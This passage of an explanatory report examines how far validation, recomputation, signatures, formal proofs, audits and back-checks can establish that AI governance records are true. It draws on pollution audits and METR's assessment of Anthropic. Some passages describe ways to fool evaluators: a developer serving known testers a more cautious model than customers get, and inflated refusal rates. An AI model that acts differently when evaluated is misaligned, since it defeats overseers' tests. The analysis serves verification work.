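| The check catches some mistakes | 30% | 5% | 140 | 760 | 15.6% |
| The check rejects true and false records equally often | 10% | 10% | 180 | 720 | 20.0% |
| Fabricators are careful and honest filers are careless | 1% | 10% | 198 | 720 | 21.6% |

If *c* equals *f*, a pass should not change confidence in a record, however many records the check rejects. If *c* is lower than *f*, a pass should slightly lower confidence. This could happen if fabricators run the validator before they file and honest developers don't.

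A pass multiplies the odds that a record is false by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*), where *c* is the check's catch rate and *f* is its false-alarm rate, so a check with a modest catch rate can't provide much reassurance. For a pass to lower the chance of falsehood from 20 percent to 1 percent, a check with no false alarms would have to catch about 96 percent of false records.

### Checks with the same blind spots

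Combining several weaker checks helps a buyer reach 96 percent only to the extent that the checks miss different records. Suppose two checks each catch half of the 200 false records. If they miss records independently, the first catches 100 and the second catches 50 of the remaining 100, for a combined catch rate of 75 percent. If they miss the same records, the combined rate stays at 50 percent. Two validators that apply the same schema are close to the second case.

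Real checks often overlap. *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* (2017) describes how staff at the UK's Government Digital Service built a web page with 143 deliberate barriers for disabled users and ran ten automatic checkers on it. The best tool found 41 percent of the barriers and the worst 17 percent. Together, the ten found 71 percent. Ten independent tools would have found about 84 percent even if each had been only as good as the worst. Some of this overlap was deliberate, because the team included barriers it expected the tools to miss.

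Separate development doesn't guarantee independence either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write the same missile-warning program without discussing it with each other. In 1984, they ran the 27 programs on a million test cases. Every program was right more than 99 percent of the time, but several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone.

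Language models overlap heavily too, which matters for panels like the three graders that Mamirov and colleagues used on AI documentation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes:

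*n* = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, *n* is 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member.

On a different task, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Using better models may not make the judges more independent, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

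Combining checks works better when they use different information. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested this on simulated databases of material properties, with errors planted in 15 percent of the records. Comparing several reports on the same material caught 58 percent of the errors. Adding other kinds of checks raised this to 81 percent, partly because those checks could find errors in the records of materials with only one or two reports.

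### Measuring a catch rate

Published error counts don't show the catch rate, because they omit the false records that passed. Suppose a validator rejects 100 of 1,000 records and all 100 are false. If the batch contained 125 false records, the catch rate is 80 percent and about 3 percent of the passed records are false. If it contained 500, the catch rate is 20 percent and about 44 percent of the passed records are false. The published count would be 100 in both cases. For the same reason, the fall in errors after the DQC rules took effect doesn't show what share of all XBRL errors those rules catch.

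One way to measure the catch rate is to plant known errors in correct records and count how many the check finds. To measure false alarms, the study must also run the check on unaltered records. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for example, AI systems review one clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with a few planted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors but says its design can't measure false alarms.

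In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a rule-based checker for research claims found all 553 planted faults, while language models given the same evidence found about 60 percent. The checker also raised no false alarms on 19 valid records, but with so few records, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 15 percent.

Such results can mislead if the planted errors are the kinds the check was designed to find. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a system that withholds unreliable answers to questions about a database. When they planted eight kinds of error from the system's own checklist, it withheld 89 percent of the altered answers. But it withheld only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers that a language model had produced on its own, along with 35.7 percent of the correct ones. Another language model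 labeled the answers as correct or wrong, and people have checked only a few of those labels.

Web accessibility checkers are a useful comparison for record validators because most of them also read a file and apply rules. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 rule-based checkers on 682 small pages, 316 of which had a fault. The best combination of their rules caught 33.5 percent of the faults, and 30.3 percent of its warnings were false. The test was hard because it concentrated on faults that often appear only when someone uses the page. But the researchers chose the combination using the same pages, which inflates its results.

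The table uses the formula to estimate what a pass was worth in three of these studies.

| What the check examined | False before the check | Catch rate | False alarm rate | False among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Zhong and colleagues) | 46% | 34% | 13% | 40% |
| Database answers (Venkat and Anjali) | 27% | 44% | 36% | 25% |
| Simulated materials data (*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*) | 15% | 81% | 3% | 3% |

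For the database answers, "passed" means the system showed the answer, with or without a warning. Someone who relied on the 89 percent catch rate for planted errors would have expected only 6 percent of those answers to be wrong, instead of 25 percent.

In the other method, called a back-check, an independent person takes a random sample of records that passed and measures the reported facts again, without introducing artificial errors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this for industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

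Under this ordinary system, auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the legal limit for particulate air pollution. Back-checks at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks, put 59 percent over the limit. So the auditors caught at most 7 of every 59 violations, or 12 percent, and at least 56 percent of the plants they passed were over the limit. Day-to-day variation in pollution can't easily explain why 73 percent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks.

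Duflo and colleagues also tested a package of reforms that included random back-checks and paying auditors from a central fund. The package reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. An audit's catch rate therefore depends on the auditor's incentives as well as the procedure.

No published study seems to have measured both rates for a validator of AI governance records. Until one does, a buyer can calculate how much a pass should raise confidence under different assumptions, but can't know which assumptions are right.

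### When passing becomes the goal

A catch rate can also change once people have a reason to pass. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that monetary statistics stopped being reliable guides after central banks adopted them as targets. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

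How much a validator's pass should raise confidence depends on how people respond to a rejection. In the first invented case above, the check rejects 60 false records and 40 true ones. Suppose the buyer insists on a pass, so the developers of all 100 revise and resubmit them. If the 60 developers with false records find and correct the mistakes, only 140 of the 1,000 records are still false, or 14 percent. If they only change whatever triggered the error message, 200 are still false, as many as before the check, and a pass shouldn't raise confidence at all. Every record passes in the end, so a reader can't tell from the pass rate which happened.

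Optimizing for a measure can be harmless. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal are very far apart. If huge gaps are not especially rare, the highest scores increasingly come from those gaps and not from real quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that the result doesn't require the goal and the gap to be independent when extreme values of both are very rare.

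Completeness scores for governance records seem vulnerable to the strong form, because a fabricated record can score 100 percent no matter how dangerous the system is. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that the benchmark scores inside a record can become targets too.

In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment. He argues that auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's procedures for controlling it. The organisation then reshapes its work to make it easy to audit, which can displace the work's original purpose. An AI developer might, for instance, spend a week filling in a model card instead of testing the model in Welsh.

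Power's account has been very influential, but its evidence is open to question. Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* acknowledges the account's extraordinary success but rejects its central idea. In *The audit society*, an essay reconsidering his book, Power (2000) concedes that many of the book's claims need more empirical support and that the audit explosion might be mainly British.

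The Gujarat experiment shows that auditing can serve its purpose instead of displacing it. When auditors began to report more truthfully, the plants cut their pollution, especially the dirtiest ones. The harm Power describes seems most likely when an organisation can satisfy the auditor without improving the work, as the plants could before the reform.

### Do readers trust validation labels too much?

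A "validated" badge could do harm if readers take it as proof that a record is true. In the first hypothetical case, a pass should raise a reader's confidence only from 80 to 84.4 percent. The available experiments don't show that people overreact to such labels, but they don't test this directly.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an adviser. One group read that an agency had certified their automated adviser as unbiased. Another read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it would consider their preferences. A third got no such assurance, and a fourth had a certified human adviser. The labels had almost no effect on trust, although the groups differed in how well they felt they understood the adviser. News that the investment had succeeded or failed affected trust much more.

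The median investment was higher with the mathematically verified adviser (€65,000 compared with €50,000), but the difference was only descriptive. The abstract also gives the sum available as €10,000, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, an error that a consistency rule would have caught.

Tausch and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. Two found that labels had no effect on trust, while another found that seals on shopping websites increased it. One proposed explanation is that a label helps only when people don't already trust the product. Its effect may also depend on what worries them. *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024) cites a study in which AI certification labels could ease concerns about privacy but not about how well a system performs.

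These studies mostly measure whether labels increase trust, not whether they increase it too much. A direct test would give people a mix of true and false records, put a "validated" badge on some of each, and measure whether the badge made them miss more of the false ones. It should include procurement officers and regulators, who may respond differently from the public.

### What validation is good for

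A check can be worth running even if a pass means little, because its rejections are often more informative. In the first invented case, 60 of the 100 rejected records are false, so a rejection raises the chance of falsehood from 20 to 60 percent, while a pass lowers it by less than five points. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, a ranked list of suspicious entries cut the number that people would have to review from 10,000 to about 1,500, and most of those were wrong.

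Validation also removes honest mistakes with very little effort. The Government Digital Service team compares automatic checkers to a spellchecker. The checkers run quickly on many pages and can report a fault almost as soon as someone introduces it, when it is easiest to correct. A developer can correct a mistyped refusal rate in seconds, before a buyer's software reads the wrong number.

The larger benefit may come from the format that validation enforces. If a developer writes that Heron-2 "handles harmful requests responsibly", a sceptic must work out what that means. A record that passes the Heron-2 schema must include a refusal rate and the name of a listed test, so the sceptic knows which test to rerun and which number to compare. Because every developer reports the same fields, a regulator can also put 1,000 records in one table and choose some to investigate without reading 1,000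 documents. If a record names a real evaluator, the regulator can ask that evaluator for the transcripts and hold someone responsible if the figure is false.

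## Which checks test whether a record is true?

Checking whether a record is true requires evidence from outside it, such as the software, model or factory it describes. The table lists six checks that go beyond schema validation. One of them, the signature check, tests who vouched for a record but not whether the record is accurate.

| Check | What it compares the record with | What it can establish | How it can fail |
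|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | The software or model itself | The value is right for this version and procedure | The tester and the customers have different versions |
| Signature | The signer's public key | Who signed the record, and that nobody has changed it since | The signer lied, or a thief used the key |
| Formal proof | A mathematical description of the code | A stated property holds in every permitted case | The property isn't the one that matters |
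| Independent audit | Evidence that the auditor collects | The facts that the auditor measured | The auditor wants to please the client |
| Random back-check | A second measurement of a few records | A likely upper limit on the share of false records | The sample is too small or predictable |
| Assessment with internal access | The company's unpublished data | Facts that outsiders can't measure | The company chooses what to show and publish |

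### Recomputation

The most direct check is to reproduce the recorded value. For a component list, a buyer can install the software and list the packages it installs, as researchers did to measure the accuracy of software bills of materials (SBOMs). For a refusal rate, an evaluator can send requests from the same test to the same model and count the refusals.

The cost of a rerun depends on the size of the falsehood it has to detect. If the true refusal rate is *q* and the evaluator sends *n* randomly chosen requests, the measured rate will fall within this distance of *q* about 95 percent of the time:

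margin = 1.96 × √[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*]

For Heron-2, with a true rate of 0.71, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 requests and 2 points with 2,000. 100 requests are plenty to expose a reported rate of 0.98, but an evaluator who suspects that the developer raised 0.71 to 0.73 needs roughly 2,000. Sending the requests costs little, but judging the answers can be expensive if people have to read them.

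A rerun can test the wrong model. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can compare hashes to confirm that the file is the one in the record. The OSCAL pipeline stores hashes of the data and weights for this reason. With a closed model, the evaluator sends requests over the internet and can't see which model answers them. A dishonest developer could give known evaluators a more cautious version than customers get. Evaluators can make this harder by also testing through an ordinary customer account.

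A rerun can also repeat the original mistake. Suppose the developer's scoring program counts any answer that begins with "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if working instructions follow. An evaluator who uses the same program will get the same inflated refusal rate. Writing a new scoring program takes longer, but it tests the claim that Heron-2 refused, not just whether the developer ran the old program correctly.

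### Signatures and provenance

To sign a record, software computes a hash of the file and combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signer approved exactly this file. If someone changes a single character in the file, the signature no longer matches.

In the first Heron-2 fraud, someone changed 0.71 to 0.98 before publication. If the evaluator had signed the original record, a buyer would have seen that the altered one didn't match the signature. But if the developer changes the figure and then signs the record, the signature is valid and the rate is false. A buyer therefore needs to know who signed the record and whether that person had measured anything.

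Provenance records apply the same technique to the history of a file. A build service, which turns source code into a finished program, can sign a statement of which code it used. A buyer can then detect whether someone swapped the program after the build. If the source code was harmful, the program will be harmful too, even though the provenance record is accurate.

Criminals have obtained valid signatures for harmful software. In August 2025 the security company Truesec described a free PDF editor that carried genuine digital certificates. The editor behaved normally for weeks after people installed it, then began to steal passwords and other data from their browsers. Checking the signature would not have revealed the theft, because the file came from the holder of the certificate.

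Signing takes a fraction of a second, so most of the work is protecting the keys and revoking stolen ones. Signatures also don't show whether records are missing. A developer with two signed test reports, one showing a refusal rate of 71 percent in English and the other 40 percent in Welsh, could publish the first and withhold the second.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can establish a claim about software for every permitted input. Someone states a property in precise mathematical terms, for example that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, and a proof checker confirms each step of the argument. Testing can't match this because even a 16-byte input has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

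Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs many unusual inputs. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). While working on them, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

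Nobody has to read the 180 million lines or trust Claude, because the proof checker checks them. The proofs also cover the compiled code that a processor runs, so a faulty compiler can't introduce an error after the proof. If a governance record stated that one of these libraries had a proved property, a buyer could check the proof on another computer. This is the one case where a machine can fully settle whether the claim is true, provided that the buyer has the same compiled code and the claim is no broader than the theorem.

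The theorems are narrow. One type shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover longer inputs, other types of chip, or functions that the test programs never call, and it doesn't show that the library gives correct answers. A record with the entry "memory_safe: true" would leave out these limits, and "secure: true" would be worse because it claims more than memory safety.

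Mathematicians face the same problem with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. This version is false because it allows any natural number, which in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, much as a schema accepts a well-formed record, but would reject any attempt to prove it.

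A mistake that makes the statement weaker is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Xena examined 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026 and found that in around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only the label "checked in Lean" could easily assume that the check covered the paper's main theorem.

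Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Running the checker can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which was too much for the computer of Xena's author and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker can also have bugs. Lean had one in 2026 that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof.

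Formal proof cannot establish most safety claims about AI models. No one has a mathematical definition of a harmful request, so the claim "Heron-2 refuses harmful requests" cannot be stated formally and proved. A developer might usefully prove that every answer passes through a monitor before it reaches the user, but checking whether the monitor recognises dangerous answers requires tests and human judgment.

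### An experiment with pollution auditors

When no program can settle a claim, a person has to investigate it, and the result depends on what that person gains by telling the truth. Duflo and colleagues tested this with the pollution auditors in Gujarat whose ordinary reports missed most violations.

The state's audit rules were strict. Since 1996 plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly audit based on three visits. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and it could close a polluting plant or cut off its water and electricity.

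But each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill, so auditors known to be lenient got more work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them, so the penalties for lying did little to deter it.

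The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
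| Back-checks | None until the end of the study | A random 20 percent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the back-checks in unannounced visits. Toward the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of plants under the ordinary system, which gave the researchers a true figure to compare with both sets of audits.

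| Share of readings within the legal limit, all pollutants | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Some false reports of compliance remained even after this fall of about 80 percent. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39 percent of plants as just below the limit for particulate air pollution, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

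Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the reformed system. Better auditors do not explain this difference, because the same people with the same equipment reported more honestly when the client no longer chose and paid them and someone might repeat the measurement.

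Plants in the reformed group also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below the ordinary group's, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The rise was small because most of the reduction came from plants far above the limit, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group made the average effect look larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

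Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own. Back-checks alone would probably have done less, since a plant that still chose its auditor could replace an honest one.

The extra fee was about 21,000 rupees ($420) per audit, plus the cost of the back-checks. An AI evaluation costs far more, and pollution is easier to measure than a model's behaviour. But many AI records depend on a similar arrangement, in which the developer chooses and pays its evaluator. Companies buy SOC 2 reports in much the same way. The allegations against Delve concern auditors who supposedly signed whatever they received.

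### Assurance of tagged financial data

Listed companies in both the European Union and the United States add machine-readable Inline XBRL tags to their financial reports, but the audit requirements differ. Under guidance the European Commission issued in 2020, an EU company's auditor must give an opinion on whether its financial statements comply with the required format, including the tags. In the United States, auditors examine a company's accounts, but the SEC doesn't require them to examine the tags.

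An auditor who compares tags with the readable report can catch mistakes that a range rule misses, such as $62.4 million tagged in place of $78 million. However, the public float is on the cover page of a US annual report, outside the financial statements, so the $78 error might have fallen outside the scope of an opinion modelled on the European one.

There seems to be no published comparison of tagging errors under the European and American systems, though the European approach sounds better. The finding that 34 percent of American filings contain an error is based on rules written for those filings, so it would not be comparable with a count of European errors under different rules.

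Figures on restated accounts don't fill this gap, because a restatement corrects the accounts themselves, and a company can publish correct accounts with wrong tags. XBRL International's *Fewer financial restatements signal rising data quality* reports that restatements in the United States fell from a peak of nearly 1,800 in 2006 to 858 in 2013 and 402 in 2022. The article adds that assurance over the tagged filings "would be a welcome enhancement". It also mentions that companies typically disclosed a problem with their own financial controls only after announcing the restatement, which should worry anyone who relies on descriptions of a company's procedures.

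### How many records should an inspector back-check?

The number of back-checks that an inspector needs depends on how common false records are. Suppose a share *p* of a large batch is false. The chance that one randomly chosen record is true is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* chosen records are true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, the inspector needs this to be 5 percent or less:

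(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 10 percent of the records are false, this is 28.4, so the inspector needs 29 checks. The last column of the table applies when a back-check detects a false record only half the time, which has the same effect as halving *p*.

| Share of records that are false | Checks needed | Checks needed if each one misses half of the falsehoods |
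|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

For small values of *p*, the inspector needs about 3/*p* checks. The size of the batch makes little difference. If 1% of the records are false, the inspector needs 258 checks in a batch of 1,000 and 299 in a batch of a million. A regulator with thousands of records therefore needs far fewer back-checks per record than a buyer with 50.

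If the inspector checks 29 records and finds nothing wrong, probably fewer than 10 percent of all the records are false. That isn't very reassuring if one false record could hide a dangerous system. Estimating the share of false records takes a larger sample. The inspector would need about 385 checks to measure a rate of about 10 percent to within 3 percentage points.

Finding a false record also doesn't correct the others. If 100 records in a batch of 1,000 are false, an inspector who checks 29 will find about three on average, leaving 97. Most of the benefit of checking therefore has to come from deterrence. In Gujarat, each reading had a 20 percent chance of a back-check. At that rate, someone who files ten false records has an 11 percent chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, a single lie worth $100,000 to a developer stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds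 $500,000, assuming a back-check always exposes it.

Inspecting a sample of records only works if the developer can't predict which ones the inspector will choose. A developer who knows that regulators always examine the largest models can be truthful about those and careless about the rest.

### False statements under three state laws

A legal penalty gives the developer a reason to write a true record, but it doesn't test whether the record is true. Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the laws differ in how much they add to the developer's own account.

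California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of these models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from misstating how they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require an independent audit, but it does protect whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management able to contradict a false record.

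New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and lets the state's attorney general sue large developers that make false statements or fail to report. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of revenue.

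Of the three laws, Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest on verification. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The other two laws rely more on someone discovering a falsehood without such an audit.

The Gujarat results suggest that penalties alone would achieve little. Auditors there could lose their certification for false reports but filed them anyway because hardly anyone checked. Audits may not help much if the developer can choose a lenient auditor and pay the fee directly. Incident reports add some outside evidence, since a serious failure can contradict an earlier claim of safety. But they arrive after the harm, and only if the developer notices the incident.

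Laws against false statements are also hard to apply to claims that are accurate but incomplete, such as Anthropic's description of its acceleration as less than a factor of two. Showing that such a claim misleads readers requires access to the evidence behind it.

### What internal access adds

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that outside evaluators can learn a lot from inside a company, though little of it may reach the public. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on October 29, with a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

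Outsiders can't reconstruct some of this evidence. Brinsa singles out the dates on which models became available to most Anthropic employees. An outsider who counts public releases will miss a model that employees have already used for months to help with research. METR also received benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

Access allowed METR to test explanations for the trend as well as measure it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence. It estimated that the models were improving at about twice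 the earlier rate, so someone who saw only the polls would badly overestimate the pace of improvement.

The figures still need interpretation. When METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work, but he still considers the central finding significant.

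According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so the cancellation isn't evidence of a bad result, but any claim Anthropic makes about that division lacks the outside check METR had planned.

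The arrangement avoids one problem of the Gujarat audits because METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR still depends on companies for future access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect this. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

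Redaction limits what outside readers can check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The hidden evidence included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so readers who haven't seen it can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion as METR.

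METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report had a similar gap. Anthropic gave METR a non-public document that included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from the staff survey. METR also drew on evidence from a previous review. For that review, it had read a version of the report then under review that included five passages missing from the public version. A member of the public would need much of the same material to check METR's criticism of the staff survey.

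A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgement without making Anthropic's technical secrets public. Until one does, a record that cites the assessment can accurately name an independent evaluator, but its readers cannot check the most important evidence themselves.
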